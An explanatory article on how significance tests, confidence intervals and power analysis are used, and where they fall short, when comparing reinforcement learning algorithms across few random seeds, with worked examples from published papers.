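# Statistical significance testing and its limits for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms

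## Why two runs of the same algorithm give different scores

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers compare algorithms by training each one several times, and can use statistical significance testing to judge whether a gap between two sets of results reflects a real difference between the algorithms or only chance. Judging this is hard because the same algorithm can do well in one run and fail in the next on the same task, and because training costs so much that most papers rely on a handful of runs.

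The program that learns is the agent. It observes a situation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, together with the next situation. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an episode, and the rewards of an episode add up to the return. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

In a maze that gives a single reward of 1 at the exit, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that gets out in 17 steps gets a return of about 0.85, and one that takes 200 steps gets about 0.14.

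### Runs, seeds and scores

A run is one complete training of an algorithm on one task, from a fresh start. In a comparison, all runs of an algorithm share the same code and hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate. They differ in their random seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. Papers often call runs "seeds".

After training, researchers usually run the agent on a set of test episodes and summarize the results as a single score, most often the average return. Scores defined in different ways are not comparable. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that some papers reported an agent's best evaluation during training while others reported its performance at the end, and that this choice changed the results by more than the real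 difference between the algorithms.

Researchers rarely stop at one task. A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks that many papers share, such as the Atari 2600 video games or the simulated walking and reaching tasks built on the physics engine MuJoCo. Raw scores on different games have different units, so researchers rescale them between two reference points. For Atari the references are usually a player that acts at random (0) and an average human (1):

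$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

If a random player gets 100 points in some game and a typical human 1,100, an agent with 600 points has a normalised score of 0.5.

### Where the variation comes from

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to evolve new learning algorithms, lists ten runs of one evolved algorithm on MountainCar. In this task, a car too weak to climb a hill directly must rock back and forth to build up speed. The car loses one point per time step and the episode stops after 200 steps, so a return of −200 means that the car never reached the top. From best to worst, the ten returns were −120.6, −120.7, −124.4, −124.8, −128.8, −134.7, −141.2, −153.9, −200.0 and −200.0. Eight of the ten runs learned the task. The baseline algorithm scored exactly −200 in all ten runs, so the evolved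 algorithm is clearly better on average. But based on these results, someone who trained it only once would have a one-in-five chance of concluding that it does not work.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the agents that one algorithm produces to individual rats of one subspecies, and divides the causes of their differences into nature and nurture. Nature is the agent's starting point. A neural network begins with random weights, so two agents differ before either has seen any data. Nurture is the experience that follows. An agent explores by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and it typically picks some of these at random. The environment may also be random. For example, a game can deal different cards, or a simulator can place the walls of a maze differently. Many algorithms also store past experience and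 train on random samples of it.

These differences can grow during training because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, and what it has learned so far determines which data it sees next. An agent that stumbles on the reward early gets more of the experience that teaches it how to find the reward again, while an agent that misses it can go on collecting useless experience for the rest of the run. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this feedback loop, since every run trains on the same fixed set of labelled examples. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained standard image classifiers 100 times each and reinforcement learning agents 100 times per task, and the classifiers varied much less from run to run.

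Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable in some settings. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents on a laptop processor and could reproduce the weights of any run bit for bit from its seed. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which researchers train most larger agents, often do not allow this. They add many numbers in parallel, the order of the additions can change between executions, and the order affects rounding. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that, in computing experiments generally, a seed fixes the sequence of pseudo-random numbers a program uses but does not by itself fix the program's result. Even a repeatable run is only one draw from the score distribution, the spread of scores the algorithm would give over unlimited runs.

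Some of the variation has nothing to do with learning at all. A score comes from a finite number of test episodes, and the same trained agent can score differently when it plays them again. Reveron-Fonseca measured how much this matters. He trained two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, on a small grid world, with 30 seeds each, and then tested the saved weights of all 60 runs three more times. For $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ test maps and $n_r$ evaluations per map, the variance of an algorithm's average score on a fixed set of maps is

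$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s\, n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s\, n_m\, n_r}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ stands for real differences between trained agents, $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}$ for differences in which maps each agent does well on, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ for luck in the test episodes. Extra test episodes shrink only the noise term. Reducing the contribution of $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ requires more training runs.

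How much each of these terms contributes to the variance depends heavily on the choice of score. With final success rate as the score, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that about ten seeds per agent would be enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points. When he used a cruder yes-or-no score for whether the agent had "acquired" the task, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance, and detecting the same gap would have taken about a hundred seeds.

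### How many runs researchers pay for

Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2021 that papers usually used three to ten runs per task, which they attributed to the computation required. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 GPU-days under the standard protocol. In *AdaStop* (2023), Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 ICML 2022 papers that used MuJoCo tasks relied on three to five runs, and only 3 had more than ten. This is a small sample from one conference, but it is consistent with the earlier estimate.

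Some papers do not report how many independent runs they used. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) found that 53 of 75 main papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together, reported the number. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues extended the same database in *How much can change in a year?* (2023) and found that papers were still leaving out the uncertainty of their results.

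A few papers from 2026 suggest that little has changed, although they can't replace a full survey. *CIG* (2026), on exploration, uses five seeds throughout, and *RLDISCOVER* uses three for most of its tasks. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten for *CRAX*, a benchmark suite for agents that must respect safety constraints, after finding that their error bars narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. Tanaka and Mahmood, who were studying variation itself, did 100 runs on each of 59 tasks.

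Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning are again using fewer runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) says that improvements in agents built on language models routinely rest on one run or a handful. In that paper, five training runs with the same update produced a particular target click at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, so a single run reveals little about the update's effect.

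Limited compute only partly explains why studies use few seeds, since researchers also choose how to divide the compute they have. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) used about 850 GPU-hours for the 168 language-model runs in its main comparison, or roughly five per run. It divided those runs among 84 combinations of settings, with two seeds each. This design covers many settings but gives very little information about any single combination, so the paper pools its settings when it tests for small differences. Reveron-Fonseca's experiments needed far less compute, with 60 runs and their re-evaluation taking about six and a half hours on one laptop.

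### Spread and uncertainty

Papers usually print a score as a mean with a ± after it, and the ± can stand for three different quantities. The standard deviation describes how far individual runs lie from their mean. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar x$ it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

The standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, describes how far the mean of $n$ runs is likely to lie from the true mean, the one that unlimited runs would give. A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range:

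$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$, found in standard tables, is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as $n$ grows. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times with new runs and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean, provided that the scores follow a bell curve. Other methods, such as the bootstrap, resample the observed runs and don't assume a bell curve.

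The ten MountainCar runs have a mean of −144.9, a standard deviation of 30.8 and a standard error of 9.7, which gives an interval from −166.9 to −122.9. Four of the ten runs, including both failures, fall outside that interval. The interval can exclude these runs without being wrong because it estimates the mean score, not the score of the next run.

The first three runs in the paper's list returned −120.7, −141.2 and −200.0. Their mean is −154.0, with a standard deviation of 41.2 and a standard error of 23.8, so the interval runs from −256 to −52. No return on this task can be below −200, so the impossible lower end suggests that a bell curve fits these scores badly. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, 56 include neither failure, and a paper that used one of those sets would make the algorithm appear to learn the task every time.

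More runs shrink the standard error and the confidence interval towards zero. The standard deviation settles at whatever the algorithm's true spread is and stays there. In units of the standard deviation, the formulas give:

| Runs | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
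| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Going from three runs to five halves the confidence interval for the mean score. After that, each halving takes three to four times as many runs. Tomilin and colleagues saw much the same pattern in their own data. Tanaka and Mahmood object to papers that present a standard error or a confidence interval as if it described run-to-run variation. Both shrink as runs are added, so even an unreliable algorithm can have a small ± if it is trained enough times.

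### Testing a difference

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three runs each of GRPO and VC-PPO, two methods of training language models by reinforcement learning, on six sets of mathematics problems. The runs' average accuracies were 50.22, 50.16 and 49.50 per cent for GRPO, and 50.39, 51.23 and 50.93 per cent for VC-PPO. The means are 49.96 and 50.85 per cent, so VC-PPO leads by 0.89 percentage points.

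The 0.89-point lead is the effect size, the difference between the two methods in units of the score. Dividing it by the run-to-run standard deviation, about 0.41 points for these methods, gives a relative effect size of about 2.2. The same lead would mean much less if single runs commonly differed by five points.

The null hypothesis is that there is no true difference between the methods, which here means that GRPO and VC-PPO have the same score distribution. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of data at least as extreme as those observed. With six scores, we can find it by counting. There are 20 ways to choose which three scores are labelled "GRPO", and under the null hypothesis the labels are arbitrary, so all 20 are equally likely. The actual labelling gives GRPO the three lowest scores, which produces the widest possible gap. Only the reverse labelling, with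 GRPO on the three highest, produces a gap as wide, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This procedure is called a permutation test.

The significance level, $\alpha$, is a threshold that the researcher sets before looking at the data, by convention usually 0.05. If the p-value is at or below $\alpha$, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant. Here the p-value of 0.10 is above 0.05, so the difference is not significant.

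A significance test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when no true difference exists. When the null hypothesis holds, a valid test at level 0.05 produces a false positive at most 5% of the time. A false negative is a nonsignificant result when a true difference exists. Its probability, $\beta$, depends on the size of the difference, the variation between runs and the number of runs. Power, $1-\beta$, is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 0.8.

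The test in the example has zero power. With three runs per method there are 20 possible labellings, and the most extreme one and its reverse make up 2 of them, so the p-value could not drop below 0.10 even if VC-PPO were ten points better than GRPO. With four runs per method there are 70 labellings and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, so a significant result becomes possible. Tests that assume a shape for the score distribution, such as Welch's t-test, can give smaller p-values with three runs, but their error rates can be wrong if the scores don't follow that shape.

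Assuming both methods' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the confidence interval for VC-PPO's lead is 0.89 ± 0.94 points, or −0.05 to 1.83. The data are about as consistent with a negligible difference as with a lead of nearly two points.

Researchers can also work backwards, from the difference they care about to the number of runs. For two algorithms with the same run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true gap of $\Delta$, the approximate number of runs for each is

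$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a significance level of 0.05 and power of 0.8, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula reduces to $n \approx 15.7\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$, so halving the gap $\Delta$ quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on the reinforcement learning stage of language-model training, applies this to a measured standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

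GRPO and VC-PPO scores vary much less. With a standard deviation of 0.41 points, detecting a true gap of half a point would take 11 runs per method, but only three exist. Even the figure of 11 is uncertain, because $\sigma$ was estimated from only six runs. If that estimate is too low, 11 runs will be too few.

### Four responses

Researchers broadly agree that runs vary and that papers include few of them, but they disagree about what to do. Some would keep the significance test and use enough runs to give it adequate power. Mathieu and colleagues, for example, propose a test that adds runs in batches until there are enough to reach a decision. Agarwal and colleagues would replace the significant-or-not verdict with interval estimates, which they consider practical with three to ten runs per task. Patterson and colleagues want stronger evidence than a handful of runs can give, and a full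 description of how performance varies between agents. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, presents evidence that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm on each task. It recommends that researchers spend less effort on ranking algorithms and more on experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves.

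## The case for significance tests with enough runs

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two sets of five training runs of the same program, a standard implementation of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions). The task was Half-Cheetah, a MuJoCo task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, and each run's score was its average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes. The first set had the higher mean score, with a p-value of 0.031 and a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference in means of 259 to 1,564 points. Both results wrongly suggested that the first set came from a better algorithm.

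A valid test at the 0.05 level makes this mistake in one of every twenty comparisons between identical algorithms, so the example does not prove the test faulty. It shows how convincing a gap between two sets of five runs can look even when the algorithms are the same. Colas and colleagues conclude that a claim of superiority needs a test with known error rates and enough runs to make those rates acceptable.

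They were building on *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), in which Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained another algorithm, TRPO, ten times on Half-Cheetah with identical settings. When they divided the runs into two sets of five, the average learning curves looked like they came from two different algorithms, with an average p-value of 0.0016 across training. The paper shows only one of the 126 possible splits, so it establishes that such a difference can occur but not how often. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already found the same thing with both TRPO and DDPG. It also noted that some public code searched for the best random seed. Henderson and colleagues listed papers that averaged only the best two, three or five of several runs, and no test can make a comparison valid after such selection.

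Henderson and colleagues tried several tests on their own data. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the algorithm ACKTR averaged 44% more than DDPG over five runs each. The t-test gave p = 0.33, and the bootstrap interval for the percentage difference ran from −81% to +112%. They recommended significance testing in general, but said that no single number of runs would suit every comparison. Colas and colleagues aimed to explain how to choose the test and the number of runs.

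### Welch's t-test

The ordinary t-test assumes that both algorithms have the same variance, which is rarely true of two different reinforcement learning algorithms. Welch's t-test drops that assumption. For algorithms with mean scores $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ runs, the test statistic is the gap between the means divided by its standard error:

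$$t = \frac{\bar x_2 - \bar x_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}}}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, $t$ follows approximately a t-distribution. This is a bell curve with heavier tails, and the tails are heavier when there are fewer runs to estimate the standard deviations from. A quantity called the degrees of freedom, $\nu$, sets their weight:

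$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{N_1^2(N_1-1)} + \dfrac{s_2^4}{N_2^2(N_2-1)}}$$

With five runs per algorithm, $\nu$ is 8 when the two standard deviations are equal and approaches 4 as one of them dominates.

The second example in Colas and colleagues compares two real variants of DDPG on Half-Cheetah. One explores by adding noise to the robot's actions and the other by adding noise to the parameters of the neural network. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905 and standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The calculation goes as follows:

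- The gap between the means is 4,905 − 3,523 = 1,382.
- The squared standard deviations are 1,798,281 and 980,100. Their sum divided by 5 is 555,676, and the square root of that, the standard error of the gap, is 745.
- The test statistic is 1,382 / 745 ≈ 1.85.
- The degrees of freedom come to about 7.4.

With 7.4 degrees of freedom, $|t|$ must exceed about 2.34 for significance at the 0.05 level. The observed value of 1.85 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, so Welch's test finds no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 1,382 ± 1,745, or about −360 to 3,130, which includes zero.

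The bootstrap test, by contrast, finds a difference in the same ten scores. It draws five scores with replacement from each algorithm's five, records the difference between the two means, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those differences form the interval, and the researcher declares a difference if the interval excludes zero. The paper reports an interval of 795 to 2,692. The 795 is probably a misprint, since the reported means and standard deviations imply an interval of about 75 to 2,690, but both intervals exclude zero.

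The bootstrap interval is narrower for two reasons. Resampled scores vary less than new runs would, because the variance of a sample around its own mean is too small by a factor of $(N-1)/N$, which is four fifths with five runs. The bootstrap also ignores the uncertainty in the standard deviations, so its multiplier is close to 1.96, while Welch's test uses 2.34. Together these make the bootstrap interval about three quarters as wide as Welch's. For bell-shaped scores with equal variances, the bootstrap's false positive rate is therefore roughly 12% with five runs per algorithm, 8% with ten and 6% with twenty.

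Colas and colleagues measured false positive rates on real scores. They took 42 runs of the first DDPG variant, drew two groups of $N$ runs at random, tested the groups against each other, and repeated this for each $N$ from 2 to 21. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so every significant result was a false positive. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap test produced false positives about 10% of the time. Welch's test stayed closer to 5% but slightly exceeded it, perhaps because the scores seemed to have two peaks. These rates come from one algorithm on one task, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the results to testing AI coding agents, treats the advantage of Welch's test as an observation from that experiment and not a general law.

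### Choosing the number of runs

A nonsignificant result with five runs may mean only that five runs were too few. Power analysis estimates the chance of that in advance. For a true gap $\Delta$ and $N$ runs per algorithm, the probability $\beta$ of missing the gap is approximately

$$\beta \approx F_\nu\left(t_\alpha - \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/N}}\right)$$

where $t_\alpha$ is the value the test statistic must exceed and $F_\nu$ gives the probability that a t-distributed number falls below its argument. More runs shrink the standard error, which makes the fraction larger and $\beta$ smaller.

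Colas and colleagues substituted their pilot values, with $\Delta$ = 1,382. With five runs, the fraction is 1.85 and the threshold is about 1.87, so $\beta$ is 0.51 and the test would miss the gap about half the time. With ten runs, the fraction rises to 2.62 and the threshold falls to 1.74, so $\beta$ is 0.19. Power is then 0.81, which meets the usual target of 0.8, so they chose ten runs. These thresholds are for a one-sided test, which checks for an advantage in only one direction. A two-sided test, the kind that gave the p-value of 0.10, needs about 13 runs for the same power.

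They then ran each variant ten times and got means of 3,690 and 5,323, with standard deviations of 1,086 and 1,454. These figures give $t$ ≈ 2.85 with about 16.7 degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of about 0.011, so the difference is now significant at the 0.05 level. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0037, which does not follow from its own summary statistics.

The weak point in this procedure is the choice of 1,382 as the gap to detect, because that number is a noisy estimate from five runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against computing power from an observed effect. A pilot that overestimates the gap leads to too few runs, and one that underestimates it can make a real effect seem impractical to detect. It is safer to choose the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Colas and colleagues also plot power for gaps from 10% to 100% of the first variant's mean. Detecting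 a 10% gap, about 350 points, would take roughly 176 runs per variant with a two-sided test.

Standard deviations from a pilot are also unreliable, and they are more often too low than too high because a few runs tend to miss the extremes of a distribution. An underestimate leads researchers to choose too few runs. For bell-shaped scores, the standard deviation from five runs is about 6% too low on average, but individual pilots can be much further off. Colas and colleagues consider a pilot whose estimate is 40% too low, which is about one standard deviation below the average estimate. To detect a true gap of 0.9 standard deviations with 0.8 power, a researcher who knew the true standard deviation would choose 17 runs. With the underestimate, the same calculation gives 7, and the real power of the experiment is then a little under 0.5.

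The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so an error in estimating the standard deviation produces a larger error in the number of runs. With five normally distributed scores from each of two equally variable algorithms, the estimated variance falls below the true one 57% of the time, and below half the true one about one time in seven. Estimates can be even less reliable when the scores have two peaks. Two of the ten MountainCar runs from *RLDISCOVER* failed completely. If the true failure rate is one in five, a five-run pilot contains no failures about a third of the time. The eight successful runs have a standard deviation of 11.6, compared with 30.8 for all ten, so a researcher who saw only successes would plan for about one seventh of the runs needed.

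Colas and colleagues suggest at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, offer a more systematic correction, which replaces the estimated pilot variance in the formula with an upper confidence bound on it. With five scores from a bell-shaped distribution, an 80% upper bound is about 2.4 times the estimated variance, so the formula gives about 2.4 times as many runs. In their experiments, this substantially reduced the number of undersized studies. The correction requires many extra runs, but a larger pilot tightens the bound and reduces the number needed.

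Researchers can also estimate power by simulation. Henderson and colleagues multiplied each algorithm's five scores by 1.25, resampled the original and improved scores many times, and counted how often the improvement was significant. It was significant in every simulation for TRPO on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, and in none for DDPG on Half-Cheetah. Whether five runs were enough to detect a 25% improvement therefore depended on the algorithm and task.

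*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) uses the same approach to explain a failed test. The paper compares a training method, Simple-PAT, with four baselines, and found no significant difference on its noisiest task with five seeds. Its simulation assumed that the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times those of Simple-PAT and found a power of 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. With fifteen seeds, the real comparison was significant against every baseline (p < 0.002). Since the simulation resampled only five scores per method, it probably understated the spread and overstated the power, as small pilots do. Testing again after adding runs also raises the chance of a false positive, which AdaStop, the test by Mathieu and colleagues, is designed to handle. Here the p-values are small enough that one extra test hardly matters.

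### Error rates of six tests

The 42 runs of one algorithm were not enough to show which test is best in general, so Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests on scores drawn from distributions they chose. These were normal, log-normal (skewed, with a long tail on one side) and two-peaked, and in some cases the second algorithm's scores had twice the standard deviation of the first's. They also trained two widely used algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on Half-Cheetah and drew samples from the real scores.

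To measure false positives, they shifted the two distributions to have the same center (the mean or the median, depending on the test), drew $N$ scores from each, applied a test at the 0.05 level, and repeated this at least a thousand times. To measure power, they shifted one distribution away from the other by a known relative effect size and repeated the procedure.

| Test | Method | Main conditions with too many false positives |
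|---|---|---|
| t-test | Compares means, assumes equal variances | One distribution skewed (about 10%), or one two-peaked with fewer than 10 runs |
| Welch's t-test | Compares means, allows unequal variances | The same, at slightly lower rates |
| Mann-Whitney | Ranks all scores together and compares the ranks | Distributions with different shapes, or two-peaked ones with different spreads |
| Ranked t-test | Applies a t-test to the ranks | The same, and also some samples below 5 runs |
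| Bootstrap | Resamples each algorithm's scores | Samples below about 40 runs, for every shape |
| Permutation | Shuffles the algorithm labels | Samples below 5 runs |

The t-test and Welch's t-test were the most robust. But when Colas and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a skewed one that had twice the spread, all the tests on means, including these two, gave false positives about 10% of the time, even with large samples. On real SAC and TD3 scores from Half-Cheetah, only the ranked t-test gave slightly too many false positives. Half-Cheetah is only one task, though, and tasks where some runs fail may be closer to the skewed case.

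The false positive rate of the rank tests rose with sample size when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, which counts against the common advice to use these tests whenever scores are not bell-shaped. The Mann-Whitney test is sensitive to whether a random score from one algorithm beats a random score from the other more than half the time. This can happen even when the medians are equal, if the distributions have different shapes, and more runs make the imbalance easier to detect. A significant result is then correct evidence that one algorithm wins more often, and is a false positive only if it is read as a claim that the medians differ.

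*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with help from an expert policy, uses 50 to 100 seeds per task, far more than most papers. It uses the Mann-Whitney test, which doesn't assume normally distributed scores, because some runs crash early and the baseline's scores have several peaks on one task. But the paper reports the average of the middle half of the scores, which the test does not directly compare, so a significant result doesn't necessarily mean that the gap between those averages is significant.

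The 2019 warning against permutation tests with few runs also needs qualifying. With two runs per algorithm there are only six ways to assign the labels, so a correctly computed two-sided p-value can never be below 0.33. Yet in the paper's power tables, the permutation test detects a relative effect of 1 in 46% of trials with two runs. The implementation probably counted only the shuffles with a larger gap than the real one and left out the real labelling, which gives a p-value of zero whenever the two groups separate completely. An exact test that includes the real labelling avoids this defect, though it remains weak with few runs. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), on safe driving agents, reports such tests for five runs against three, where the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/56.

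### How many runs the simulations call for

The power of Welch's test depends on the relative effect size. Colas and colleagues report these probabilities of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 level:

| Runs per algorithm | Effect 0.5, normal scores | Effect 1, normal scores | Effect 2, normal scores | Effect 1, SAC and TD3 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
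| 10 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | about 1 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.97 | about 1 | 0.97 |

With five runs, an improvement as large as the run-to-run standard deviation goes undetected nearly three times in four. The bootstrap test's higher power in the same case, 0.46, is no reason to prefer it, because a test that rejects the null hypothesis too readily finds more false differences as well as more real ones.

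From these tables, the paper recommends about 100 runs for a relative effect of 0.5, about 20 for an effect of 1, and 5 to 10 for an effect of 2. The first figure is higher than necessary, since the sample-size formula gives about 64. The simulations tested 50 runs, with a power of 0.69, and 100 runs, with a power of 0.94, but nothing in between.

Detecting the difference between SAC and TD3, a relative effect of 0.93, with tests on means probably takes closer to 20 runs than the 10 to 15 stated in the text. In the power table for these two algorithms, Welch's test has a power of only 0.59 with ten runs and 0.88 with twenty, even for a slightly larger effect of 1. The lower estimate seems to come from a table with swapped column headings, because that table lists some power for the Mann-Whitney test at two runs, where the test cannot reject at all.

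Current recommendations in computing are lower than these numbers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends at least 10 seeds per configuration, and at least 30 if the effect is small. In the simulations, tests with 10 seeds detect an effect of 1 about half the time, and tests with 30 seeds detect an effect of 0.5 about half the time.

Colas and colleagues also recommend a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, so that the true false positive rate stays below 0.05 even when the scores violate the test's assumptions. This requires about 50% more runs for the same power. In 2018 they advised against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs. They raised that minimum to 50 in 2019, after simulations on a wider set of distributions showed that 20 was too few.

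### Correcting for many comparisons

All of these error rates apply to one comparison, and papers usually make many. If a researcher runs 24 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no true difference exists anywhere, the probability of at least one false positive, the family-wise error rate, is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests $m$:

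$$\alpha_{\text{Bonferroni}} = \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

When each of $m$ tests uses a significance level of $\alpha/m$, the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances, which is at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms (DDPG, ACKTR, TRPO and PPO) on four tasks with five runs each, which makes six pairs per task and 24 t-tests in all. In their tables, twelve of these tests have p-values below 0.05. Only three remain significant with a Bonferroni correction for all 24 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0021. Six remain if each task is treated as a separate family of six tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0083. The choice of family can thus double the number of significant differences, so it is best to make it before seeing the results.

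A correction reduces power. With a threshold of 0.0021, a comparison needs about twice as many runs as at 0.05 to reach the same power. The Holm-Bonferroni method recovers some of the lost power and gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

With few runs, a correction can make significance impossible. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) applies the Holm method to 24 tests, covering six scenarios and four performance measures, with seven seeds per configuration. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the runs by seed and uses the sign and rank of each difference. Seven differences have only 128 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. The Holm method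 requires the smallest of the 24 p-values to be 0.0021 or lower, so no difference between the configurations could be significant, however large. At least ten seeds would be needed. The paper states that its compute budget determined the number of seeds, not a power calculation.

*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) also uses seven shared seeds and states that its p-values are uncorrected. One result has p = 0.016, the smallest value its exact test can produce. It would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons but not for four.

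Learning curves raise the same issue, because a researcher can test for a difference at every checkpoint. Colas and colleagues suggest choosing a rule beforehand, for example that one algorithm wins if more than 50 of the last 100 checkpoints show a significant difference. If the algorithms are identical, the expected number of false positives among 100 tests is $100\alpha$, so the probability of 50 or more is at most $100\alpha/50 = 2\alpha$. Testing each checkpoint at 0.025 therefore keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 0.05. The bound holds even though neighboring checkpoints have similar scores.

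### Claims that two algorithms perform equally well

Papers often describe a new method as "on par" with an older one because a test found no significant difference. This is a mistake because power analysis shows that, with three or five runs, a test will most likely find no significant difference even when a substantial one exists. Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test for such claims. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the methods differ by at least $\delta$, and the researcher must find evidence against it. At the 0.05 level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

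In the five-run comparison of the two DDPG variants, the 90% interval extends from about −20 to 2,785. Claiming equivalence would require a margin of nearly 2,800 points, more than half the better variant's average score. The nonsignificant p-value of 0.10 is not evidence that the variants perform alike, and the later ten-run experiment found a difference.

Equivalence takes many runs to establish. Knopov and Shvai revisited an earlier comparison of two ways to train an energy-based model, a type of neural network outside reinforcement learning. With two runs per method, the average scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. With an equivalence margin of 0.01, two runs had only about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence, and 0.8 power would have taken 12 runs per method even if the two were identical. Critics of significance testing would give up yes-or-no verdicts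 because nonsignificant results are routinely misread, but Knopov and Shvai keep the test and recommend reporting the interval and the margin with it.

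## The case against yes-or-no verdicts

Agarwal and colleagues prefer interval estimates to significance tests because a test only labels results significant or not significant, and people misread both labels. An interval shows which sizes of improvement are compatible with the data.

The argument against yes-or-no verdicts comes from a long dispute in statistics. The American Statistical Association (ASA) took its first formal position on a specific matter of statistical practice in a statement that Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) introduced in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. One of the statement's six principles is that scientific conclusions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) went further and proposed dropping thresholds as the default in research and publication.

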